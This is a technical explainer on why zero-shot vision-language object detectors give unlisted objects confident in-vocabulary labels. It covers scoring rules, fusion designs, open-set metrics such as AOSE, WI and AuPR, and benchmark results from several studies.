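# Rejecting out-of-vocabulary objects in zero-shot vision-language detectors: why unknown classes get confident known labels, and what the remedies achieve

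## What does it mean for an object to be outside a detector's vocabulary?

An object detector finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and gives each box a class name. Older detectors could use only a fixed set of names, the twenty or eighty classes that people had drawn boxes for in the training images. A vision-language detector takes its class names as text when it is used and compares image regions with them, so a user can ask for traffic lights even if the training data had no boxes around traffic lights.

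A detector's vocabulary is the list of class names that the user supplies. A scene usually contains objects that the list doesn't cover. A class on the list is in-vocabulary (IV), and one that appears in the images but is not on the list is out-of-vocabulary (OOV). A detector should reject an OOV object, either by giving it no label or by marking it as unknown. Detectors often give it one of the listed names instead, sometimes with high confidence. Researchers call this mistake an open-set error, and it matters most where machines act on the labels, as in driving or robotics.

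### How a region gets its name

*Zero-Shot Object Detection* (Bansal, Sikka and colleagues, 2018) introduced the problem of detecting classes that have no boxes in the training data. Its model placed image regions and class names in one vector space and gave each region the nearest name. Later detectors used the same idea with vectors from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

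The detector that Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe in *RegionCLIP* shows the usual sequence. A region proposal network first marks candidate boxes, or region proposals, that seem to contain some object or other, without naming them. A pooling step then takes one feature vector, $v$, for each box from the image encoder. The text encoder turns each class name, set in a short sentence such as "A photo of a kite", into a prompt embedding, $t_j$. The detector scores each region against each name by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

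$$s_j=\frac{v\cdot t_j}{\|v\|\,\|t_j\|},\qquad p_j=\frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, a preset constant. A smaller $\tau$ concentrates more of the probability on the best match. The region takes the name with the highest probability. When Zhong and colleagues use the model without further training on boxes, they also take the geometric mean of this probability and the proposal network's "objectness" score, so a region that clearly looks like an object scores higher, whatever the object is.

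Plain CLIP classifies image regions badly because it learned to match whole images with text. Its accuracy fell from 60% on ImageNet, a classification dataset, to 19% on LVIS, a detection dataset with a similar number of classes, even when it was given perfect boxes. RegionCLIP tries to close that gap with extra training on regions.

OWL-ViT, which Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (2022) present in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*, has no proposal network. Its image encoder represents a picture as a sequence of at least 576 tokens, which correspond loosely to patches of the image, and the model predicts one box and one class vector from each token. It also replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so each name gets its own yes-or-no probability. *Video OWL-ViT* (2023) describes the sigmoid's input as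 the inner product of the class vector and the prompt embedding, shifted and scaled by learned constants. Minderer and colleagues chose the sigmoid because one object in a large detection dataset can correctly carry several labels. Every name can score low at once under a sigmoid, which is impossible under a softmax, but under both the top score still belongs to a name on the list.

Most detectors therefore add an entry for background, meaning road, sky, wall and anything else that isn't an object of interest. This takes only one more vector. In *Region-Aware Pretraining for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (2023), the detector trains against the embeddings of its base categories, and at test time the comparison runs over a longer list that includes the novel categories and "background". Zhong and colleagues represent background by a vector of zeros. Of the seven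 detectors that Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues tested in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024), six have one of these two kinds of background entry, and all seven still make many open-set errors.

The contents of the background class are unknown. Bansal and colleagues noted early on that a training region without a label may show sky, or it may show an object that no annotator boxed. A model that learns to map everything outside its training classes to a single background vector may keep doing so at test time and miss even objects whose names are in its vocabulary. As an alternative, Bansal and colleagues spread the background regions over a large set of other class names. *Frustratingly Simple but Effective Zero-shot Detection and Segmentation* (2023) compared a fixed background vector, the average of the training-class embeddings and a vector learned during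 training. The learned vector worked best for classes without training boxes.

Training images contain many unannotated objects, and *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) points out that ordinary training teaches a detector to treat unknown objects as background. Some OOV objects are therefore classified as background. The user then gets no wrong label, but also no warning that anything is there, which is still a failure if the object is an obstacle on a road.

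### When the list changes the image features

RegionCLIP and OWL-ViT compare image and text only at the last step, when they compute the similarity score. Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf call this late interaction in *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (2026). Minderer and colleagues stress that it lets a user embed the names once, reuse them for every image and run thousands of queries at a time. It also makes the role of the vocabulary easy to follow, because the boxes and image features don't depend on the list of names. OWL-ViT scores each name with a separate sigmoid, so deleting one doesn't change the scores of the others.

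Early-fusion detectors mix text into the image features before they predict anything. The best-known example is Grounding DINO. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, join all the class names into one text and let it act on the image at three points:

- In the neck, the layers between the image encoder and the prediction stage, cross-attention carries information from text to image and back.
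- The model then keeps 900 of its image features, out of more than 10,000, as starting points for boxes. It picks those with the highest dot product with any word in the text, so the list already influences where boxes can arise.
- Each layer of the decoder, which refines the boxes, attends to the text again.

The model computes its class scores only after these steps, by taking dot products between each candidate object and each text token. A mask stops unrelated class names from influencing one another inside the text encoder, but they can still influence the image features.

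Ruis and colleagues gave Grounding DINO a photograph of a golden retriever and the single prompt "tractor", and it confidently detected a tractor. When they inspected the fusion layers of LLMDet, a related detector, they found that with "tractor" as the only word, every part of the image took up some tractor information. This happens because attention distributes a fixed total of weight over the available words and has no option to reject them all. When they added "grass", which the photograph does contain, the false detection usually disappeared.

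*Grounding DINO 1.5* (2024) compared early and late fusion and found that early fusion tended to detect more of the objects and draw better boxes, while late fusion was generally more robust against hallucinated objects. The final design keeps early fusion and adds more negative examples in training. *DETR-ViP* (2026) similarly describes fusion as making the regions that respond to a prompt stand out more. This helps when the prompt names an object that is in the image.

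The two families are not sharply separated. Ruis and colleagues class YOLO-World, a fast detector, as late interaction. But according to *NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026), YOLO-World multiplies the feature at each image location by a weight that depends on the location's best match with any listed name, so the list does alter the image features, though only by scaling them.

### A name missing from the list

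*OOVDet* (Su, Huang and Chen, 2026) illustrates the problem with a street scene and the list "car, traffic light, traffic sign". Car is a seen class because the training data contain boxes around cars. Traffic light and traffic sign are unseen classes because the training data contain no boxes around them, and the detector can find them only by comparing image regions with the embeddings of their names. All three classes are in-vocabulary because they are on the list. If a dog crosses the road, it is an out-of-vocabulary (OOV) object because "dog" is not on the list, and any label the detector gives it from the list will be wrong.

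Unseen and OOV classes are easy to confuse because neither has training boxes in this setting. But the detector is given the name of an unseen class and not the name of an OOV class. Good results on traffic lights, an unseen class, show that a detector can apply what it learned to a new word, but they are little evidence of how it will handle the dog, which is OOV.

Miller and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a detector faces an open-set situation whenever an object's class is missing from the query set, the list of class names it is given. A dog is therefore outside the vocabulary if "dog" is not on the list, even if the training data contained many dogs. Since 2013, researchers had studied open-set recognition as a problem of the finite training set, where a classifier met a class it had never learned. Vision-language models train on internet-scale data that include most object classes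 anyone could think of, but Miller and colleagues argue that the finite query set brings the closed-set assumption back. The model compares each region only with the names on the list, as if one of them must fit.

On this definition, an object is out-of-vocabulary (OOV) only relative to a list of names. If the user adds "dog" as a fourth name, the same dog in the same photograph becomes in-vocabulary (IV), with no change to the model's weights. In OWL-ViT, the list can differ from one image to the next. Researchers can therefore make any labelled object OOV for a test by deleting its name from the list.

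Miller and colleagues tested the effect of a larger vocabulary on image classifiers by adding more and more nouns from the lexical database WordNet to the 1,000 class names of ImageNet. As the list grew, the classifiers became less accurate on the original classes and worse at telling known objects from unknown ones. This doesn't settle the matter for detectors, but it gives no reason to expect that listing every possible object would solve the problem.

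### The task in formal terms

Su and colleagues turn the street scene into a task that they call zero-shot out-of-vocabulary detection. The training set has boxes for $S$ seen classes. The test images contain three groups of classes:

$$C_{\text{test}} = C_{\text{seen}}\cup C_{\text{unseen}}\cup C_{\text{OOV}},\qquad (C_{\text{seen}}\cup C_{\text{unseen}})\cap C_{\text{OOV}}=\varnothing$$

$C_{\text{unseen}}$ holds $Z$ classes that have names but no training boxes, so the vocabulary has $K = S + Z$ names. $C_{\text{OOV}}$ holds everything else. Because that group has no natural limit, the task collapses it into one class, and for each region the detector must output

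$$[\text{seen}_1,\dots,\text{seen}_S,\ \text{unseen}_1,\dots,\text{unseen}_Z,\ \text{OOV}]$$

In the smaller of the paper's two benchmarks, $S$ is 10 and $Z$ is 5, and five further classes serve as unknowns. The detector need not distinguish between kinds of OOV object, so labelling both a dog and a fallen branch "OOV" counts as correct. Background is not among these outputs, but the training loss covers $K + 2$ categories, presumably the $K$ names plus one entry each for OOV and background.

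In 2018, Bansal and colleagues had already divided classes into three groups: seen, unseen and all others. They used the third group as a source of labels for background regions during training, and at test time their model chose only among unseen names. Su and colleagues require the detector to report objects in the third group. The definition of Miller and colleagues covers this problem, so Su and colleagues' claim that nobody had explicitly formulated it is too strong. Their additions are the split of the vocabulary into seen and unseen classes and the explicit OOV output.

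OOVDet describes the OOV classes as "entirely unknown to the model". This is true in the sense that the detector receives no boxes or names for them, but its pretraining very likely included them. OOVDet builds on RegionCLIP, which learned from web captions with a pool of several thousand object concepts, and the benchmark's unknowns are everyday classes.

### Neighbouring tasks

Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025), in *Towards Open World Detection*, define out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as recognising inputs that lie outside a model's training experience. OOD and OOV objects are not always the same. If a detector trained only on boxes of cars, a traffic light is new to it but is IV when the user names it. A car is familiar to that detector but becomes OOV if the user leaves "car" off the list. The two notions coincide in the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tune a vision-language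 detector on a fixed set of classes and then query it with exactly those names, so no queried class is unseen. The detector must give each box a score that separates known objects from unknown ones.

Open-world detection adds a learning step to OOV rejection, which only marks objects as unknown. In the formal version in *Objects in Semantic Topology* (2021), the detector at time $t$ marks objects outside its known classes as unknown. A person then chooses some of the new classes and labels them, and at time $t+1$ the detector learns them without retraining from scratch.

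A detector prompted for a class that is absent from the image may label something else as that class, such as a dog as a tractor. This is also an open-set error by Miller and colleagues' definition, but Ruis and colleagues test only whether the detector avoids reporting tractors, not whether it marks the dog as unknown. False tractors and other open-set errors also have at least partly different causes. Ruis and colleagues trace the false tractors to fusion layers, but RegionCLIP, which has no fusion layers, still makes open-set errors.

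The literature uses terms such as "open-set" and "zero-shot" inconsistently. Liu and colleagues treat open-set, open-world and open-vocabulary detection as one task, which they call "open-set" detection. The task is to find whatever the user names, and it does not include rejecting other objects. Minderer and colleagues call detection of a class "zero-shot" if the detector saw no boxes of that class in training. Liu and colleagues require only that the detector did not train on the test dataset's training split, so it may have seen boxes of the same classes in other datasets.

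## How is rejection measured, and how do existing detectors score?

When an object's class is not on its list, a detector can label the object as a listed class, mark it as unknown, or draw no box around it. A missing box is harmless in a photo search but can cause harm on a road.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a detector can fail on an unknown object. The object is misclassified if a predicted box fits it but has a known class's label, and ignored if no predicted box fits it. A box fits if the area it shares with the annotator's box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover, which is an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. Several common measures count only one of these failures, so a detector can score well on one measure and badly on another.

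### Scores at a single threshold

Every detection comes with a score, and the user discards detections below some threshold. Suppose that at the chosen threshold a detector makes 100 detections of listed classes, and 80 of them are correct. The images also contain 50 unlisted objects. The detector gives 15 of these a listed name, marks 10 as unknown and ignores the other 25.

Absolute open-set error (AOSE) is the number of unknown objects that get a known label, which is 15 in the example. AOSE grows with the size of the test set, so Montoya and colleagues divide it by the number of labelled unknown objects to get the normalised open-set error, which is 15/50, or 0.30. OOV recall, which most papers call unknown recall, is the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector both locates and marks as unknown, which is 10/50, or 0.20. The ignored share is the remaining 0.50, or one minus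 the sum of the other two rates.

Wilderness impact (WI) measures how far the unknown objects lower the precision of the known-class detections. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Without the unlisted objects it is 80/100, or 0.80. The 15 mislabelled objects add 15 wrong detections, which lowers it to 80/115, or 0.696. WI is the ratio of the two precisions minus one:

$$WI=\frac{P_{K}}{P_{K\cup U}}-1=\frac{80/100}{80/115}-1=0.15$$

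Su and colleagues multiply the result by 100, which gives 15. The 80 correct detections cancel out of the ratio, so WI before this scaling is the number of mislabelled unknowns divided by the number of other known-class detections, 15/100. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) states WI in this form. If the detector had made the same 15 mistakes and 1,000 other known-class detections, AOSE would still be 15 but WI would fall to 1.5.

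WI and AOSE can therefore rank detectors differently. Both papers also compute WI at the score threshold where the detector finds 80% of the known objects, so mistakes scored below that threshold don't affect WI. In Su and colleagues' larger benchmark, RegionCLIP has the highest AOSE of 13 methods, at 8,252 against 5,596 for the next highest, yet only four methods have a lower WI, possibly because many of RegionCLIP's mistakes have low scores.

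WI also has more than one version. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) points out that the common formula assumes a detector that cannot reject, and prefers a version that credits correctly marked unknowns. If the example detector's only "unknown" outputs were the 10 correct ones, and these counted as correct detections, its precision with unlisted objects would be 90/125, or 0.72. WI would then be about 11 instead of 15 for the same behaviour.

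Now take a detector that makes the same 100 detections of listed classes but ignores all 50 unlisted objects:

| Measure | Example detector | Detector that ignores every unlisted object |
|---|---|---|
| AOSE | 15 | 0 |
| Normalised open-set error | 0.30 | 0 |
| WI (times 100) | 15 | 0 |
| OOV recall | 0.20 | 0 |
| Share of unlisted objects ignored | 0.50 | 1.00 |

This detector's AOSE and WI are perfect, but its OOV recall is the worst possible. A car that relied on it would get no warning of any of the 50 objects. The survey *Open World Object Detection* (2024) lists AOSE, WI and unknown recall among the field's widely used measures. A low AOSE or WI is evidence of good rejection only if the recall is well above zero.

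A detector can also get high recall by covering the image with "unknown" boxes, but its unknown precision would usually be low. Unknown precision is the share of "unknown" boxes that match a labelled unknown object. If the example detector drew 40 "unknown" boxes to get its 10 right, its unknown precision would be 0.25.

### Scores across all thresholds

*Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) criticizes AOSE and WI for describing a detector at only one operating point. A stricter threshold removes open-set errors but also loses correct detections, and a single number can't show how many correct detections are lost for each error removed.

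Average precision (AP) summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes. OOV average precision is the AP for "unknown", treated as one more class. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* argues that researchers need this figure to judge the detection of unknowns, and notes that few studies had reported it by 2022.

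A likely reason is that nobody can say exactly which unknown objects a detector ought to find. Zhang, Lu and Betz give the example of a bowl of soup, where it is unclear whether each piece of vegetable or meat counts as an object. Annotators also leave some objects unlabelled. If a detector correctly marks an unlabelled traffic cone as unknown, the box is counted as a false alarm. OOV average precision therefore tends to understate a detector's real precision.

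Other metrics consider only the detections a detector has already made, and measure how well a score separates correct detections of known classes from detections of unknown objects. FPR95 is the false positive rate, the share of unknown-object detections that pass the threshold, when the threshold is set so that 95% of correct detections pass. A lower FPR95 is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct detection scores higher than a randomly chosen detection of an unknown object, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

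FPR95 and AUROC compare the share of correct detections that pass a threshold with the share of unwanted ones that pass, so they don't depend on how many unwanted detections there are. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 correct detections and has an FPR95 of 10%, so the threshold that keeps 950 of them also passes 10% of the unwanted detections. With 1,000 unwanted detections, 100 pass, and 90% of all the detections that pass are correct. With 100,000 unwanted detections, 10,000 pass, and only 9% of all the detections that pass are correct.

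Precision at 95% recall is the figure that fell from 90% to 9%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AuPR) summarizes precision and recall across every threshold. OOV average precision is the same kind of area, but it measures how well a detector finds unknown objects, while AuPR here measures how well the detector's scores separate correct known-class detections from open-set errors.

### The first systematic measurement

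Miller and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure open-set errors systematically in vision-language models. The main difficulty was identifying these errors, because a false "car" box in an ordinary test may surround an unlisted object, but it may also be a duplicate, a badly placed box around a real car, or a confusion between two listed classes.

Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each image twice. They used 4,952 validation images from COCO, a standard detection dataset, with 36,781 annotated objects from 80 classes. In the first run, they gave the detector all 80 class names and collected its correct detections. In the second run, they removed the name of every class in the image, so every detection was an open-set error. For a picture of a dog and a car, the list would contain the other 78 names. They tested how well the detector's scores separated the correct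 detections of the first run from the errors of the second.

They applied this to seven detectors: OVR-CNN, ViLD, OV-DETR, RegionCLIP, Detic, VLDet and CORA. The table gives the results with the ordinary softmax or sigmoid score. The last four columns are percentages.

| Detector | Correct detections | Open-set errors | Errors per image | AUROC | AuPR | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision |
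|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVR-CNN | 13,544 | 190,146 | 38 | 93.0 | 75.4 | 13.0 | 42.9 |
| ViLD | 16,011 | 1,485,600 | 300 | 97.0 | 60.1 | 7.5 | 15.4 |
| OV-DETR | 15,818 | 1,485,600 | 300 | 97.4 | 75.8 | 5.9 | 47.3 |
| RegionCLIP | 15,741 | 493,940 | 100 | 95.4 | 73.1 | 9.9 | 39.4 |
| Detic | 14,670 | 495,200 | 100 | 95.0 | 72.6 | 8.1 | 42.2 |
| VLDet | 14,751 | 112,923 | 23 | 92.8 | 79.8 | 21.9 | 48.5 |
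| CORA | 13,763 | 495,200 | 100 | 95.0 | 67.2 | 8.1 | 24.7 |

In this table, recall is the share of a detector's own correct detections that pass the threshold, not the share of all 36,781 objects. Precision counts only open-set errors as mistakes.

The error counts are the least informative figures. Detic and CORA made exactly 100 errors per image, ViLD and OV-DETR made exactly 300, and RegionCLIP made just under 100. These round numbers suggest that each detector has a fixed limit on how many boxes it can return. Miller and colleagues set no minimum score, so a detector could reach its limit by including very low-scoring boxes. They warn against judging a detector by its error count alone, since even a large number of errors is harmless if they all have very low scores.

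These counts are also not comparable with AOSE, which counts unknown objects. Miller and colleagues count detections, including several boxes on one object and boxes on bare wall. Even VLDet, which made the fewest errors, made about three for every annotated object in the dataset.

The precision figures are more useful because they take the scores into account. At a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct detections, 21.9% of the accepted detections are correct for the best detector and 5.9% for the worst. Miller and colleagues also tried replacing the softmax score with cosine similarity or entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the names. These alternatives helped some detectors a little and made others worse. For RegionCLIP, entropy cut precision at 95% recall from 9.9% to 3.9%.

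For RegionCLIP, the published percentages imply that the loose threshold lets through about 136,000 open-set errors, or 27 per image. A strict threshold, at which 95% of accepted detections are correct, lets through only about 330 in the whole dataset, but it discards 61% of the correct detections.

The same table shows how AUROC can mislead. ViLD has a higher AUROC than VLDet (97.0% against 92.8%) and a much lower FPR95 (about 13% against 44%, calculated from the other figures). Yet at 95% recall ViLD accepts some 188,000 errors and VLDet about 50,000. ViLD produced so many more errors that even a small share of them is a large number, and many of the extra ones were presumably weak guesses that any threshold would remove. Miller and colleagues therefore prefer AuPR, on which VLDet is the best of the seven detectors and ViLD the worst.

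ViLD also has the highest mAP on the listed classes, 46.4%. Miller and colleagues found that more accurate image classifiers tended to be better at rejecting unknowns, but they found no clear relation between accuracy and rejection among detectors.

They also compared open-set errors with closed-set errors, in which the detector confuses one listed class with another. In all seven detectors, the scores separated correct detections from open-set errors less well than from closed-set errors. The drop in AuPR was largest for ViLD, from 75.6% to 60.1%, and smallest for OV-DETR, from 78.1% to 75.8%. There were 1.8 to 11.7 times as many open-set errors as closed-set errors. That ratio is less reliable than the AuPR comparison, because every box in the second run counts as an open-set error, while a closed-set error must overlap an annotated object.

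The protocol has two limits that matter for remedies. It depends on complete labels, because if annotators missed a cat, "cat" would stay on the second list and a correct detection would count as an error. It also doesn't measure OOV recall, so a detector that returned nothing in the second run would get a perfect score, whether it recognised the objects as unknown or failed to notice them.

### What "confident" means for a detector

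Miller and colleagues found in their detailed results that image classifiers make overconfident errors, while underconfident correct detections are the bigger problem for detectors. This qualifies the claim, often made in papers on this problem, that detectors mislabel unknown objects with high confidence. Su and colleagues make this claim, and Miller and colleagues make it about vision-language models in general.

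They ran the same kind of test on six image classifiers with 50,000 ImageNet pictures. At 95% recall, 46.2% to 58.4% of the accepted predictions were correct, far more than for the detectors. At 95% precision, the classifiers kept 3.4% to 11.1% of their correct predictions, while the detectors kept 15% to 49%.

The difference at 95% precision is more informative than it first appears because the detectors had the harder task. They had between 8 and 94 open-set errors for each correct detection, while the classifiers had fewer than two for each correct prediction. This suggests that the detectors' errors did not often receive top scores, since they would otherwise have far outnumbered the correct detections at any strict threshold. Histograms of the scores support this interpretation, as many of the detectors' correct detections have low softmax scores, in the same range as the errors.

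Miller and colleagues show highly confident errors from every detector that score above the strict threshold. But most open-set errors in detectors are "confident" only in the sense that they score as high as many correct detections. The user has to set a low threshold to keep those correct detections, which also lets the errors through. A remedy that raises the scores of correct detections could therefore help as much as one that lowers the scores of errors.

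### Later results for vision-language detectors

Later studies test newer detectors and include some measures that Miller and colleagues did not use, but they also change the task. Miller and colleagues had already tried extra negative prompts on the seven detectors, with inconsistent results.

Su and colleagues report OOV recall and OOV average precision for RegionCLIP, the baseline for their method. RegionCLIP has no built-in "unknown" output, so the figures presumably describe a version with an added OOV entry.

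| Benchmark | OOV classes | WI | AOSE | OOV recall | OOV average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOV-VOC | 5 | 4.96 | 2,567 | 45.1% | 5.6% |
| OOV-COCO | 40 | 3.34 | 8,252 | 16.8% | 4.6% |

On OOV-COCO, the detector mislabelled or ignored about five of every six unknown objects. OOV-COCO also has the lower WI, so a reader comparing the benchmarks by WI alone would conclude that RegionCLIP handles its 40 unknown classes better than the other benchmark's 5. The low average precision on both benchmarks means that "unknown" boxes were often wrong or poorly ranked, though missing labels may partly explain the low scores.

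Ruis and colleagues come closest to repeating the second run on newer models. They prompt detectors with absent classes and find that early-fusion models lose far more accuracy than late-interaction models when they must avoid false detections.

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) test a related ability in *SAM 3*. Their model receives an image and one short noun phrase and must outline every matching object. Many of the test phrases are hard negatives, plausible descriptions of things that are not in the picture. One measure, a Matthews correlation coefficient, scores only whether the model correctly decides if the named thing is present. It is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for decisions unrelated to the truth.

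On average over one part of the benchmark, Grounding DINO scored 0.12, LLMDet 0.17, OWLv2 (the successor of OWL-ViT) 0.23 and SAM 3 0.76. On another part, where Carion and colleagues also tested people, SAM 3 scored 0.82 and people scored 0.94. The three older detectors were only slightly better than chance at deciding whether a named object was present, although they do well on standard detection benchmarks.

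Some of SAM 3's lead may come from the benchmark, because Carion and colleagues built it and the training data with closely related methods, and the training data also contain hard negatives. In a shorter training run, increasing the number of hard negatives per image from 0 to 30 raised the presence score from 0.44 to 0.68, while the accuracy of the outlines hardly changed. The ability to reject a prompt therefore depends heavily on training, and a model can locate objects well without it.

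The presence score falls both when a model makes an open-set error and when it misses an object that is present. It does not reflect unlisted objects that the model does not label.

### Objects that get no box

The strongest evidence on objects that detectors miss entirely comes from detectors with fixed class lists. Montoya and colleagues examined an existing benchmark that uses AUROC and FPR95 to test detectors on images of unknown objects. They found that a Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes made no predictions in 59% of the images from one source and 45% from another. AUROC and FPR95 are computed only from detections, so those images did not affect the published scores.

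Montoya and colleagues then built new test sets that vary in how closely the unknown objects resemble the known classes, and ran three types of detector on them with a range of rejection methods. When the unknowns were similar to known classes, such as a zebra for a detector that knows horses, the methods correctly found about 14% of them on average. Of the least similar unknowns, some groups of methods found about 3% and others about 9%. The detectors located similar objects more easily but were more likely to label them as a known class, and they mostly drew no box around dissimilar objects.

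AUROC barely reflected this. With one of the better scoring rules, an ordinary Faster R-CNN reached an AUROC of 87.4% on a set of similar unknowns, even though it overlooks most of what it should report. The result depends on the threshold, which Montoya and colleagues set for the best accuracy on known classes. A lower threshold would give the rejection methods more boxes to work with but would also produce more false detections.

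Zhang, Lu and Betz show that a confidence threshold removes unknown objects because their scores resemble those of background. They tested Deformable DETR, a standard detector for the 80 COCO classes, on COCO-Open, which has 1,853 labelled unknown objects, over four times as many as the dataset it extends. They compared the detector's confidence scores for known objects, unknown objects and background using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. The distance between unknown objects and background was 0.126, much smaller than the 0.405 between unknown and known objects. The best method in their comparison reached an unknown recall of only 39.2%.

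A vision-language detector offers a way round this that a fixed list doesn't, because the user can simply ask for "object". Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tried five such general prompts on 179 street photographs, each with one labelled obstacle. They used a low score threshold of 0.1. The table shows how many of the 179 obstacles each detector missed:

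| Prompt | Grounding DINO | OmDet | MDETR | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 25 | 27 | 38 | 157 |
| "object . animal . person" | 12 | 15 | 19 | 95 |
| "object on the street" | 17 | 53 | 18 | 46 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 61 | 25 | 75 | 170 |
| "something on the street" | 79 | 140 | 59 | 139 |

With a suitable prompt, three of the four detectors missed at most about a tenth of the obstacles. A conventional Faster R-CNN missed 142. But small changes in wording had large effects. Grounding DINO missed more than three times as many obstacles when the prompt said "obstacle" instead of "object" on the street. The low miss rates also came with many false detections. Grounding DINO's best prompt produced 2,540, about 14 per photograph, although some may be unlabeled real objects.

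An obstacle is no longer strictly outside the vocabulary once "object" is on the list. The experiment therefore measures how many unnamed things a detector can locate when the user asks for them in general terms, not how many it would box when the list contains only "car", "traffic light" and "traffic sign".

Naming the class exactly doesn't guarantee a box either. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors on aerial photographs with about 86,600 labelled objects, all from classes on the list. OWLv2 found 25% of them and YOLO-World 1.5%. Grounding DINO found 3.9% when given the class names separately and 0.3% when given them all at once. With a prompt worded for aerial pictures, it made 160 false detections and 93% of its detections were correct, but it missed 84,544 objects. This is close to the silent detector in the worked example, except that the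 user had asked for the objects it missed.

To find the cause of the misses in street scenes, Mütze and colleagues also used an image generator to paint thousands of unusual objects into the photographs, each described by up to four random dictionary words. The kind of object made little difference, but its position mattered much more, and the same few scenes repeatedly produced most of the misses across the sets of generated images. Some objects may therefore get no box because of where they are, even if their class is familiar, and a remedy that only relabels existing boxes can't recover them.

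## How does the scoring rule turn a weak match into a confident label?

Su and colleagues attribute confident mislabelling to overfitting, in which training on the in-vocabulary classes makes a detector assign those labels too readily. But some of the problem exists before fine-tuning. It comes from the rule that turns similarities into scores and, in early-fusion detectors, from mixing text into the image features.

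### Softmax scores

Suppose the list is "car, traffic light, traffic sign" and a dog crosses the road. The dog's region has cosine similarities of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.17 with the three names. These numbers are invented, but CLIP's real cosines lie in a similarly narrow band. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP on whole images with 100 known classes. A cosine cutoff of about 0.26 kept 95% of the images of known classes. By that standard, even the dog's best match, at 0.22, is weak.

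The softmax divides each cosine by the temperature before it exponentiates. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) gives 100 as CLIP's default scale, which amounts to a temperature of 0.01. The probability of "car" is then

$$p_{\text{car}}=\frac{e^{22}}{e^{22}+e^{18}+e^{17}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}+e^{-5}}\approx 0.976$$

So the detector calls the dog a car with a probability of about 98%. The second form of the equation depends only on the gaps between the cosines. The temperature multiplies each gap by 100, so a lead of 0.04 over "traffic light" becomes odds of $e^4$, or about 55 to 1. Cosines of 0.32, 0.28 and 0.27 would give the same 98%, although 0.32 would be a strong match. The 98% is the probability of "car" assuming the region is one of the three things on the list.

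A fourth, negative entry changes the result if the region is close enough to it:

| Entry | Cosine | Three names only | Negative entry at 0.24 | Negative entry at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.22 | 97.6% | 11.9% | 86.2% |
| Traffic light | 0.18 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Traffic sign | 0.17 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Negative entry | 0.24 or 0.20 | – | 87.8% | 11.7% |

If the negative entry scores 0.24, it takes about 88% of the probability and the detector rejects the dog, even though 0.24 is also a weak match. If it scores 0.20, the detector still labels the dog a car. A negative entry therefore has to match the dog better than any listed name does, but it doesn't have to describe the dog well.

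The OOV entry also has to be part of the sum in the denominator, since otherwise it could not take any probability away from the listed names. In the training loss that Su and colleagues print, the denominator covers only the $K$ listed names, which is presumably a misprint.

It would be wrong to conclude that the softmax should simply go. At a temperature of 1, the same three cosines give 34%, 33% and 33%. The label is still "car", but the score no longer looks confident, and Ming and colleagues found that such scores reject unknown images better than raw cosines do. For an image of an unknown class, CLIP's cosines with the known names tend to be nearly equal, while an image of a known class has one name clearly above the rest. When the temperature is high compared with the cosines, the top softmax score is approximately

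$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{s_{\max}-\bar{s}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of names, $s_{\max}$ the highest cosine and $\bar{s}$ the average one. The score thus measures how far the best match stands out from the average. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known ones, ranking images by their highest raw cosine wrongly accepted 69% of unknown images at the threshold that kept 95% of known ones. The softmax at temperature 1 cut this to 43%. On easy tasks, such as telling car models from unrelated scenes, the two scores did equally well.

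Ming and colleagues also prove that, if the unknown images' cosines are nearly equal in this way, the softmax with a temperature above a certain value is no worse than the raw cosine. They put that value at about 0.65 for one of their tests, so the guarantee doesn't cover CLIP's default of 0.01.

Miller and colleagues compared softmax and raw cosine scores in five image classifiers, and softmax had the higher AuPR in all five. Results for detectors were mixed, but switching to raw cosine cut ViLD's AuPR from 60.1% to 33.1%. Softmax scores can therefore help rank detections even when they are misleading as probabilities.

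### Why the background entry seldom helps

RegionCLIP represents background as a vector of zeros, so the similarity between background and any region is 0. If a listed name has a cosine similarity of 0.22 with a region and the temperature is 0.01, background gets a probability of about $e^{-22}$, less than one in a billion. Background can score highest only if training has pushed the region's similarity with every listed name down to about zero or below. That may happen for road and sky, but a dog that slightly resembles a car will keep the name "car".

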